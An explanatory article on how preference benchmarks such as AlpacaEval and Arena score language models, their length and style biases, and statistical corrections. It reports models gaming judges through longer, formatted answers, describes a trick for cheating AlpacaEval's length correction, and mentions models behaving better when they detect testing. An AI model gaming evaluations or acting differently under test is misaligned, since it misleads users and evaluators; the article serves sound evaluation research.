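# Why preference benchmarks such as AlpacaEval reward long and false answers, and why some AI labs decline to optimise for them

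## How a preference benchmark ranks language models

A preference benchmark scores a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by how often a judge prefers its answers to another model's. The judge is either a person who votes or a second language model, known as a judge model. Two of the best-known preference benchmarks are AlpacaEval, which researchers at Stanford University released in 2023, and Arena, a public voting site that was previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*. Developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model and to show how a finished model compares with its rivals. But both kinds of judge tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers and can miss false statements, so a model can rise in the ranking without becoming more useful or accurate. Some developers compete for rank anyway,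 others keep the rankings but correct the scores, and a few labs decline to optimise for them.

### Why compare answers in pairs

Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark because they come with an answer key. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes two ways for a program to mark them. The program can check which option the model gives the highest probability, or it can let the model write its answer and look for the right letter.

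A request like "How do you make a good campfire?" has no answer key. One workaround is to write a reference answer and measure how closely the model's wording matches it, which is roughly what older metrics such as ROUGE do. Zhang, Mai and colleagues give an example in *HELM Instruct* of how this fails. Suppose someone wants an idea for the weekend and the reference answer is about sport. A model that suggests dinner with friends gives a good answer but gets a very low score, because the two texts share almost no words. Adding more references helps little, since nobody can list every acceptable reply.

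Comparing pairs of answers doesn't require an answer key. The judge sees one request and two answers, and only has to pick the better one. People and language models can both do this quickly.

The drawback is that the result is purely relative. A high score shows that a model beats its opponents, but not how good any of them are. For example, Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a model's Arena rating whether it hallucinates (presents false or invented statements as fact) 1% of the time or 50%. Their own test instead gives each answer a mark from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, including completeness and conciseness.

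A single verdict also combines different qualities. Zhang and colleagues compare two answers about smelly gym shoes, one two sentences long and the other a list of seven tips with explanations. A reader in a hurry might well choose the short one, while a reader who wants ideas might well choose the long one. A benchmark that records only which answer is better leaves that choice to the judge's taste.

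### AlpacaEval step by step

AlpacaEval turns these comparisons into a percentage. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out the procedure:

1. The tested model answers 805 fixed instructions. These come from several older datasets and are mostly simple requests, such as how the US states got their names. The average length is about 165 characters, according to EvalScope's *alpaca_eval*, the documentation of a testing toolkit.
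2. The software pairs each answer with one from the baseline, a fixed model that serves as the opponent of every tested model. The baseline's answers are already on file.
3. A judge model receives the instruction and both answers and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is the better one. The software shuffles the order of the two, because judge models tend to favour an answer for its position.
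4. The software averages the 805 probabilities and multiplies by 100. The result is the win rate.

In symbols:

winrate(m, b) = 100 · E[f(z_m, z_b, x)]

Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline model and x is an instruction. The models' answers to x are z_m and z_b, f is the judge's probability that z_m is better, and E is the average over all instructions.

If a test has three questions and the judge returns 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.6, so the win rate is 60%. If the judge could return only a win, a loss or a tie, the same results would become one of each, and the win rate would be 50%. With probabilities, a strong preference on one question can outweigh a mild one on another.

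Dubois and colleagues point out two convenient properties of the formula. A model compared with itself scores exactly 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 60% into 40%. The formula has no separate term for truth or usefulness. They affect the score only through f, which is meant to approximate which answer a person would choose.

The win rate also depends heavily on the opponent, as the move from version 1 to version 2 showed. In version 1, the baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the judge was GPT-4. Version 2, which AlpacaEval's documentation dates to January 3, 2024, made GPT-4 Turbo both baseline and judge and replaced the yes-or-no verdict with the probability in step 3. GPT-4's win rate was 95.3% on version 1 but 23.6% on version 2 in March 2024, mostly because the opponent was much stronger. That month, the maintainers changed the default metric to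 a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

### MT-Bench, Arena-Hard-Auto and Arena

MT-Bench also uses a judge model. Each of its 80 prompts has two turns, a question and a follow-up. The judge model grades each answer without comparing it to another model's, and the reported score is the average over both turns. Because there is no comparison, MT-Bench is a preference benchmark only in a loose sense, but it belongs with the others because the judge model's preferences directly affect the grade.

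Arena-Hard-Auto, or Arena-Hard, is closer to AlpacaEval, and despite its name it doesn't use human votes in its scores. According to *AERO* (2026), a paper on a training method, it has 500 prompts, an early version of GPT-4 as the baseline, and a judge model that compares the answers. The benchmark has an official style control, which is a statistical adjustment for length and for formatting such as headers and bold text. The benchmark's second version has a similar correction for length alone. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) explains that this changes only how the software combines the judge's verdicts into a score, and leaves the answers and verdicts as they are.

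Arena uses human votes. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. There is no fixed list of questions and no fixed baseline. Instead, Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess. Every model gets one number, R, and the chance that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their numbers. On the usual Elo scale the relation is:

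P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

The software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. Under Arena's policy (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

These ratings can make small differences look large. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the weekly ranking, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520 for the week to November 22, 2026. By the formula, a 7-point gap means that voters would choose Carbon over Argon about 51% of the time. Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1488 points, would still win about 44% of its comparisons with Carbon. IT之家 advises readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties.

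Dubois and colleagues treat Arena as the "silver standard" that AlpacaEval is meant to approximate cheaply. They call it silver rather than gold because internet users may also focus on superficial features of an answer and pay less attention to whether it is true.

### From measuring preferences to training on them

Developers also use preferences to train models, so the flaws of these benchmarks matter beyond the ranking. A language model first learns only to predict the next piece of text. In a later stage, called preference tuning, developers train it to produce answers that people, or other models, prefer. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer that people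 picked. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

Reward models in this recipe usually make the same Bradley–Terry assumption as Arena's ratings, that one number per answer is enough. Tsai and colleagues note the known limit that no set of scores can reproduce people's choices if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

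Tuning uses the same kind of comparisons as a preference benchmark, and sometimes the same model makes both. In the main experiments of Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the answers that went into training and later judged the results on AlpacaEval. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. Part of this gain could be a better fit to GPT-4o's preferences, but probably not all of it, because 62% of the gain remained when a different model did the rating and GPT-4o still judged.

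Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for the measure. Dubois and colleagues apply this idea to length. Suppose longer answers are better on average, because a model that knows more has more to say. A judge that favours longer answers will then often be right. Once developers notice this, they can train models directly for length, which makes length a poor guide to quality.

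AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot. Its makers did not control for length or style because human raters in their data showed preferences similar to the automatic judge's. According to Dubois and colleagues, it became clear how far AI systems could exploit those preferences only after AlpacaEval had become a public leaderboard.

A bias such as length bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers more than their content warrants, can enter at three points.

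- **Human labels.** The people who compare answers for training data may pick the longer one because it looks more thorough. AlpacaEval's maintainers noticed that their own paid raters often put style ahead of factual accuracy.
- **The reward model.** It learns from those labels that length pays, and may apply the lesson more rigidly than any rater would. The language model then learns to write at length because this raises its score.
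- **The judge.** A judge model has usually gone through preference tuning itself, so it may have picked up the same taste. Human voters on a site like Arena may share it too.

If the bias exists at all three points, nothing in the process will reveal it. The tuned model writes longer answers, the judge picks them more often, and the developer takes the higher win rate as progress.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes what looks like a case of a model picking up a bias from its training labels. The researchers tuned one model on GPT-4o's preferences and another on preferences set by a crude rule based on the size of the model that wrote each answer. The model tuned on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average and did poorly on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers think this is probably because GPT-4o favoured long answers in training and the benchmark's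 length correction then penalised them. They proposed this explanation after the fact and did not test it separately.

### Who still uses AlpacaEval in 2026

The leading labs no longer compete on AlpacaEval. Lambert places it with MT-Bench and Arena in the "chat era" of 2022 and 2023, and says attention has since moved to hard mathematics, programming and long professional tasks. Of the three benchmarks, only Arena still draws the newest models from the big companies. The AlpacaEval code has had little recent work, and Beam's *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, a page that tracks the activity of software projects, labels it stale.

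OpenAI has also retired AlpacaEval 2's original judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the model as shut down on March 26, 2026, and lists it again among those due to be shut down on October 23. The baseline's answers are still on file, but the same judge can no longer score new models through OpenAI's service.

The benchmark is still used mostly by researchers who study preference tuning on small open models. *AERO* (November 2026) uses it as the main outside test, as does *LSC-DPO* (October 2026), together with MT-Bench. Developers of fully open models have kept it too. *Olmo 3* (2025) switched to GPT-4.1 as the judge, which its developers expected to be more reliable and which cut the cost by about 90%. OpenAI plans to shut GPT-4.1 down on January 14, 2027, so this judge will soon need replacing too.

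Other groups have made their own changes:

- *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline and has GPT-4.1 judge them.
- *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses only the first 200 of the 805 instructions, to save money.
- *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) runs a multilingual version with a GPT-5 model as judge, and takes as its baseline the model as it was before preference tuning.

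An "AlpacaEval score" from 2026 can therefore mean quite different things, and it is only safe to compare scores from the same paper. Even then, a small gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Lambert reports that scores from repeated runs of the version the Olmo 3 team used had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, higher than for most of the other tests in the same comparison.

The choice of benchmark can reverse a result. *LSC-DPO* used Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, to test models that an earlier project had tuned on preferences. Every one scored below the model it had started from, although the tuning had seemed to help on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The paper still uses those two as its main tests, citing reproducibility. That is a fair reason, since the judges keep changing, but it means that the paper's main results come from the two tests on which this sort of tuning looks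 best.

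## The case for preference leaderboards and for competing on them

Developers need to know whether the newest version of a model is better than the last one, and asking people is slow and expensive. Builders of preference benchmarks argue that a judge model's verdicts nearly match people's for a fraction of the price, and that votes from millions of users are better still. If they are right, a developer that tunes its model to climb the ranking is mostly improving the model. A high rank can also be worth money, even if the ranking is inaccurate.

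### What a judge model saves

AlpacaEval's documentation compares its original GPT-4 judge with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For 1,000 comparisons, the judge cost about $14 and took 24 minutes, while the workers cost $300 and took about ten hours.

At those rates, a full run of 805 comparisons costs about $11 with the judge model and $240 with people. A research group testing 20 versions of a model would pay about $220 instead of $4,800. AlpacaEval 2 is cheaper still, at under $10 a run, and each run takes under three minutes. Few university groups could afford to pay people for every experiment, so without a judge model they might not compare their models at all.

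The low price would be no use if the verdicts were arbitrary, so AlpacaEval's developers checked them against human choices. For each of about 650 instructions, they had four people choose the better of two answers. They then checked whether each person's choice matched the majority of the other three. If three people prefer answer A and one prefers B, each of the three A voters matches the majority of the others and the B voter doesn't, so the human score for that pair is 75%.

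Averaged over all the pairs, a single person matched the majority 65.7% of the time. The same calculation gave the GPT-4 judge 69.2%.

It may seem odd that a language model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. The explanation is that one person's choice is a noisy guide to what most people would choose. AlpacaEval's documentation separates two kinds of error:

- Variance is how often a single verdict differs from the usual verdict of the same source. It was 14.6% for GPT-4 and 34.3% for people.
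- Bias is how often the judge's usual verdict differs from the usual human one. It was 28.4% for GPT-4, and it is zero for people by definition.

GPT-4's verdicts are therefore much more consistent than those of a group of raters, but they consistently differ from the raters' verdicts on some pairs. More votes reduce variance but not bias. A developer who doubts one rater can ask five more and take the majority, but running GPT-4 five more times will mostly produce the same verdict. So GPT-4 can replace one paid rater, but these figures don't show that it can replace a panel.

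Even the judge's lead over one rater is small. With 650 instructions, the sampling error on each percentage could be nearly 2 points, so it is safer to call the judge about as good as a single rater than better.

### Why a judge can be wrong on many answers and still rank models well

A judge that misses the majority choice 31% of the time can still be useful for a leaderboard, which only has to put the models in the right order. Many of the individual mistakes can cancel out in the ranking.

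Suppose a judge gets 30% of comparisons wrong at random. If people would prefer the tested model's answer in a share w of cases, the judge will on average report:

measured win rate = 0.7w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.4w

A model that people prefer 60% of the time scores 54%, and one they prefer 70% of the time scores 58%. The gap shrinks from ten points to four, but the better model still ranks higher if there are enough questions.

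Averaging over 805 questions cancels out the judge's mistakes only if they are random. If the judge favours bulleted lists, a model that writes a lot of them will gain on question after question, and averaging won't remove the advantage.

A judge's agreement with people on single answers can differ greatly from its agreement with them on how models rank. AlpacaEval's developers had several judges rank nine models, then measured how well each ranking correlated with the one from human choices, where 1 means an identical order. A GPT-4 judge from another project agreed with people on 65.3% of single answers, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the human one. A cheap GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed slightly more often, at 65.7%, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.78. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed 62.2% of the time, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.27.

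The developers warn that correlations from nine models are not very reliable. Their larger check used 22 models and almost 18,000 human comparisons, and the judge's win rates had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ones. That is a strong result, but it probably overstates how well the judge ranks models. The 22 models ranged from LLaMA 7B, a small model without any chat training, to several of OpenAI's, and models are easier to rank when some are far better than others. Model developers at the top of a leaderboard care about much smaller gaps.

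A comparison with Arena is more convincing, because Arena's voters were not involved in AlpacaEval. Even before correction for length, AlpacaEval 2's ranking correlated at 0.93 with Arena's. A test that costs less than $10 reproduces most of a ranking that depends on large numbers of volunteers. This correlation is probably the best evidence for using models as judges, though it would also appear if Arena's voters and the judge shared the same weaknesses.

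### The limits that AlpacaEval's developers state

AlpacaEval's documentation recommends the benchmark for quick, repeated checks during development, but advises against using it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

AlpacaEval's instructions may not represent what people do with advanced models. The developers think this makes the best closed models look more similar to open ones than they are. But in an earlier project, they found that win rates on these instructions closely matched win rates on requests that users had typed into a demonstration of Alpaca.

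Another is that the benchmark doesn't measure harm. A model could give dangerous advice in pleasant, well-organised prose and lose nothing for it.

The judge also has biases. When only one of two answers contained a list, the GPT-4 judge picked the answer with the list 69% of the time, while people picked it 61% of the time. The developers found that judge models tend to prefer answers from models similar to themselves. They also concluded from reading examples that these judges give more weight to style than to content, including its accuracy.

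That last problem affects the agreement figures too. The human choices came from 16 crowd-workers, who also tended to put style first. If the judge and the workers both miss a false statement in a well-written answer, that counts as agreement. So 69.2% measures how well GPT-4 predicts these workers' choices, and a judge that checked facts more carefully might have scored lower. The documentation also acknowledges that none of this tests whether a win rate against a baseline is a good way to evaluate models.

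AlpacaEval's developers therefore make a modest case for it and give little reason to compete on the public leaderboard, although the same documentation explains how to submit a model. The leading labs have left that leaderboard anyway, and its last official update was on December 27, 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software vendor Klu. The argument for competing now depends mainly on Arena.

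### Arena's argument from fresh questions

A fixed test becomes less reliable over time because its questions, once public, can end up in training data. A model may then do well by having memorised the answers. Arena has no fixed list of questions, so a developer can't know in advance what visitors will ask.

Arena's staff studied 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024, counting a prompt as new if nobody had entered a sufficiently similar one before. LMArena's blog post on the study, *How Many User Prompts are New?*, puts the long-run share of new prompts at about 70% to 80%.

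Many of the repeats are harmless. Variations on "hi" make up 2.1% of the data, and the site removes these duplicates before calculating the rankings. Other repeats come from people who send the same request several times in a row.

Repeated questions are a bigger problem when users choose them because they are known to be hard for language models, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". People ask these when a new model appears. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* reports that freshness fell sharply in the week of August 8, 2024, when a developer released an update. So the questions are least fresh when a new model is collecting its first votes, and a developer could easily prepare for the famous ones. Still, a test with 70% new questions is far harder to memorise than one with 805 questions that have been public since 2023.

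Arena added another argument in its October 2026 funding announcement, which IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) quotes in Chinese. Arena claimed that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. Such a model may behave better on the test than in ordinary use. Requests from Arena's visitors presumably look more like ordinary use, although some visitors ask familiar test questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry".

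Arena's supporters sometimes take this reasoning too far. The episode notes to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an interview with the company's chief executive, call the platform "immune to overfitting", which means developers can't fit a model to the test without improving it more generally. Fresh questions prevent a model from memorising answers, but it can still learn what voters like, because voters can bring the same tastes to every new question. If people tend to choose confident answers with neat headings, a model can learn to write that way even for questions it hasn't seen.

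### Is it bad to learn what voters like?

Arena replies that its whole purpose is to learn what people like. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, a researcher's blog post, quotes the organisers as saying that a good result means "our community likes it". The post proposes that Arena release all its data so that every developer can train on it. Rankings would then be fairer, since no company would have a private advantage, and readers could decide how much weight to give the community's approval.

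LMArena goes further in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a reply to critics of the private tests that developers run on the site before a release. It argues that any sizeable rise in a model's score has to come from a substantial improvement in the model. It also argues that Arena helps companies find their best model, which benefits both the companies and the public.

Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive and co-founder, tells voters that they are "guiding AI towards your values" in *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 message to users. He also compares voting on Arena with voting in a democracy.

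For many requests, no expert can decide what a good answer looks like. If someone wants a birthday message for a colleague, the best message is more or less the one they would choose to send. A developer that ignores public votes still has to rely on someone's taste, often that of its own staff or a small group of paid raters. AlpacaEval's pool had 16 raters, while Angelopoulos says Arena has more than 10 million monthly visitors and 82 million votes. Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a podcast with Arena's founders, that tests written only by experts are no longer enough.

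The comparison with democracy is weaker. Arena's voters are self-selected and aren't much like the general public. According to Latent Space, a quarter of them develop software for a living. Most conversations also end without a vote. Angelopoulos's figures work out at about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although some of those conversations may not have offered the chance to vote.

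The timing of the vote matters more than who casts it. People vote after reading two answers, usually before they have acted on either. This is fine for a birthday message. But if someone asks how to treat a burn or fill in a tax form, the answer they prefer at first may turn out to be the worse one a week later, after their vote has been counted. The argument that preference is the goal works best when the answer people like is also the one that serves them well.

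### What a high rank is worth to a developer

A company might have good reasons to compete even if it doubted all the arguments above. Most customers can't test dozens of models themselves, so a public ranking gives them a simple guide. The news report *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) describes Arena as a leaderboard that every major lab uses. Journalists follow it too, as IT之家's weekly reports show. For a company with no famous name and little money for advertising, a high ranking is free publicity.

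The best-known example is Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Google tested it on Arena under the code name "Nano Banana" before its release in August 2025, and the name caught on with the public. The notes to the Latent Space interview with the head of Arena credit this episode with changing Google's market share overnight and moving billions of dollars in stock value. The head of Arena has an obvious interest in that claim, and the model might have done just as well without the leaderboard if people simply liked its pictures. But the episode shows that testing a model on Arena can also promote its launch, which a multiple-choice benchmark is unlikely to do.

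A high rank should also help a company attract investors and job candidates. Investors want outside evidence that a young company can compete, and researchers usually want to join a team that is doing well. But there is much less evidence for these effects than for the effect on attention, and a company that raises money after a good result may have raised it because of the model itself rather than its rank.

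Arena's growth is a sign of how much the industry wants this kind of evaluation. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, which gives AI labs and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform with its users. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, three times its value seven months earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). IT之家 reported that by October it had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

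Revenue rose even faster, from an annualised $30 million in January to $100 million in June. An annualised figure projects a recent period over a full year, so $30 million means about $2.5 million a month. Customers pay by usage, so revenue could also fall quickly.

This growth is good evidence that companies will pay to learn what users prefer. It is weaker evidence that a high rank benefits a company, and it doesn't show whether the ranking is right. The growth also means that Arena earns money from some of the companies it ranks. Its chief executive responds that nobody can pay to be added to the public leaderboard or removed from it.

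The commercial argument for competing on leaderboards holds for each company as long as customers pay attention to the ranking, even if every company privately thinks the ranking rewards the wrong things. A lab that refuses to add the headings and cheerful tone that voters like may lose customers to one that adds them.

### What would have to be true

Arena no longer relies on votes alone. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), another report on the October funding, notes that the company now also measures factuality and has released an Alignment Index, which measures how far models depart from human values in real use. According to IT之家, the index checks whether a model does things the user didn't ask for, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. These additions are sensible, but Arena would hardly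 need them if voters reliably penalised such behaviour.

The commercial argument holds as long as customers keep looking at the leaderboard. The claim that tuning for preference makes models better depends on three more demanding conditions. Longer answers must win because they contain more of what people need, rather than because they look more thorough. Judges and voters must notice false statements often enough that a model loses more by inventing facts than it gains by sounding sure of them. A model tuned to climb the ranking must also improve, or at least not get worse, on tests that don't measure preference. If models regularly made large gains in rank without improving on those tests, Arena's claim that a higher score requires a better model would be wrong.

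## The case for keeping the leaderboards and correcting them

Some researchers accept that judges and voters have biases, but would rather correct the scores than abandon them. If a judge favours long answers, the leaderboard's operators can estimate how much length raises a score and subtract that amount. The benchmark stays cheap and quick, and developers gain less by padding their answers. AlpacaEval introduced a correction for length in March 2024, and Arena introduced one for length and formatting in August 2024. Both make the rankings harder to exploit, but this kind of correction removes only the effects of features that somebody has thought to measure.

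### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

Dubois and colleagues fit a statistical model to the judge's existing verdicts and use it to predict how a language model would score if the compared answers were equally long. This score can't be observed directly because each answer has only one length. The method requires no new answers or calls to the judge.

The statistical model is a logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum into a probability:

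P(m wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). A sum of zero gives 50%, a positive sum gives more and a negative sum gives less. With m as the tested model, b as the baseline and x as the instruction, the terms are:

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b. This is the general difference in strength between the two models.
- **Length:** φ · tanh((len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s). The difference between the lengths of the two answers is divided by s, the standard deviation of such differences. The coefficient φ is how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length.
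- **Instruction:** (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x. Here γ_x is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ values are how much each model's chances depend on that difficulty. This term makes the other estimates more precise.

The tanh function converts any number into one between −1 and 1. It rises steeply near zero and then levels off, so an answer gains a lot from being somewhat longer than its rival and little more from being far longer.

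To correct the score, the software sets the length term to zero and averages what is left over all the instructions:

winrate_LC(m, b) = 100 · E[logistic(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)]

Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with a model term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 1 and an instruction term of zero. If its answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or about 0.76. The sum is then 0.36, which gives a raw win rate of 58.9%. Removing the length term leaves −0.4 and a corrected win rate of 40.1%, so the model appeared to beat the baseline only because its answers were longer. If they were two standard deviations longer, the raw win rate would rise to 63.7%, but the corrected rate would still be 40.1%.

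The difficulty values come from a single regression over all the models on the leaderboard. The software then estimates the other numbers for each model separately, from that model's own 805 verdicts, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones.

Like the raw win rate, the corrected score is 50% when a model is compared with itself, and two models' scores against each other add up to 100%. This is because every term in the formula is zero when a model faces itself and changes sign when the two models swap places. Many simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by answer length, lose these properties.

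### What happened when models were told to write more

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer the same instructions as usual, as concisely as possible, and with as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% for concise answers to 64.3% for detailed ones. The correction narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, gained nothing from length after the correction. Its raw score had risen from 13.7% to 24.6% as its answers got longer, but its three corrected scores were all between 23.0% and 23.7%. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 still gained, with a corrected score of 18.2% for concise answers and 30.3% for detailed ones. Across the models, the typical variation between the three versions fell from about 25% of the score to 10%. Some of the remaining variation may be deserved, because a model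 told to give details might include useful ones it would otherwise leave out.

The correction also changed the leaderboard. One version of GPT-4 wrote answers averaging 1,140 characters, compared with the baseline's 2,049. Its score rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it moved up 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Open models that had gone through preference tuning fell the most, including one from Snorkel that dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the idea that open models had been exploiting AlpacaEval's length bias, though it doesn't show whether their developers did so on purpose.

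The correction also raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the highest figure the researchers knew of for any automatic benchmark. But a correlation of 0.94 leaves little room for improvement, and the gain had a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The test with concise and detailed answers is stronger evidence that the correction works, because the effect is much larger.

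### Cheating the correction

A developer could try to exploit the correction by taking GPT-4's answers, keeping only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cutting the rest to a few characters. The raw win rate is only 3.7%. But because the short answers lose and the full-length ones win, the regression attributes the losses to length. Setting the length term to zero removes most of the penalty for the ruined answers, and the corrected score rises to 25.9%.

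Dubois and colleagues limit this trick with regularisation, penalising large values of the length coefficient φ. The regression then attributes poor results to the model term first, and uses length only for what remains. This reduced the cheating score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on scores obtained without the trick.

A score of 12.2% is still more than three times the raw score. But the trick isn't much use to a developer that already has GPT-4's answers, because the versions of GPT-4 on the leaderboard had corrected scores of 30% to 38% for their full answers.

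The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones that others had proposed. A length-balanced win rate splits the questions by whether the tested model wrote the longer or shorter answer and gives both groups equal weight. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw score by a function of the average difference in length.

| Method | Points gained by cutting bad answers short | Variation between concise, usual and detailed answers | Rank correlation with Arena |
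|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

Length balancing is easy to cheat because it gives equal weight to the questions where a model writes the longer answer and those where it writes the shorter one, even if one group is tiny. Suppose a model writes the longer answer to 795 questions and wins 30% of those comparisons. It writes the shorter answer to the other ten and wins eight. Its length-balanced win rate is the average of 30% and 80%, or 55%.

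Length normalisation is a more serious alternative because it is simpler than length control and resists this kind of cheating better. Dubois and colleagues chose length control mainly because its results can be read as win rates and because it did better on the other two measures.

### Comparing answers of similar length from the start

Another option is to compare answers of similar length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose a version of AlpacaEval called AdapAlpaca, which has five baseline answers to each instruction instead of one. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one baseline for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the baseline from the same range, so a 700-word answer is compared with the baseline from the 600-to-800-word range.

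The judge then compares two real answers of similar length, so nobody has to estimate what it would have preferred if the lengths had matched. The lengths can still differ, since a 210-word answer can face one of 390 words. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may also get worse when a model has to lengthen or shorten it to fit a set length.

The five sets of baseline answers provide another test of AlpacaEval's regression, because the same model wrote all of them. Against the ordinary baseline, the raw win rate rose from 20.7% for the shortest set to 71.2% for the 600-to-800-word set, while the length-controlled rate rose only from 43.8% to 54.3%. For the longest set, the length-controlled rate fell to 36.2%, below the shortest set's, although the raw rate was still 67.0%. Hu and colleagues think that very long answers become less consistent, which may explain some of the fall. But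 the raw rate dropped by only about four points, so the correction may also penalise answers of this length too heavily.

Hu and colleagues also had 25 people compare the answers. All of them worked in the tech industry and knew about language models, and five judged each part of the test. With baselines of similar length, the judge model's win rates for GPT-4 were within about one point of the human ones.

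The researchers argue that length control did much worse. For GPT-4's concise answers, people gave a win rate of 10.8% against the ordinary baseline, while the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. The raw rate, at 16.0%, was much closer. But this comparison is partly unfair to length control, which isn't meant to predict how people vote when one answer is far longer than the other. It is meant to estimate the result at equal length, so a better comparison is with the human votes on answers of similar length:

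| Answers | Human votes, similar length | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, concise | 29.6% | 35.2% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 56.0% | 54.1% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 7.2% | 25.7% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 42.0% | 38.6% | 50.8% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 8.6% | 31.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 40.0% | 38.5% | 42.7% |

For detailed answers, the length-controlled rate is within four points of the human votes for all three models, and always closer than the raw rate. For concise answers it is always too high, by about 22 points for Qwen. A likely reason is that a model told to be brief rarely writes as much as the baseline, so the regression has few examples near equal length and has to extrapolate. Length control therefore seems reasonably accurate for models that write a lot, which it was designed to correct for, but it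 can overrate models that write very little.

Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to check how much of the gain from preference tuning is due to length. They tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after tuning with DPO, which had made the answers longer. The largest model gained 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 against baseline answers of similar length, while the smallest gained 4.7 and 3.2. So the judge still preferred the tuned models when length gave them little advantage, but AlpacaEval had made the improvement look larger than it was.

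### Style control on Arena

Arena can't prepare baselines in advance, since its visitors may ask anything. It uses a regression instead. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post by the group that ran the site at the time, explains how the method adds features of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ_1 · Z_1 + γ_2 · Z_2 + γ_3 · Z_3 + γ_4 · Z_4)

The β values are the strengths of the two models. The Z values are the differences between their answers in length, headers, lists and bold text, and each γ measures how much voters care about one of those features. The style-controlled ranking uses only the β values.

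For length, Z is based on the relative difference:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

LMSYS gives an example with tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are almost the same length, while an answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20. The gap is 20 tokens in both pairs, but the formula gives about 0.02 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

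Length mattered far more than formatting, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are scaled in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time. That is equivalent to a lead of about 43 Elo points, while the top two models in IT之家's report for November 2026 were only 7 points apart.

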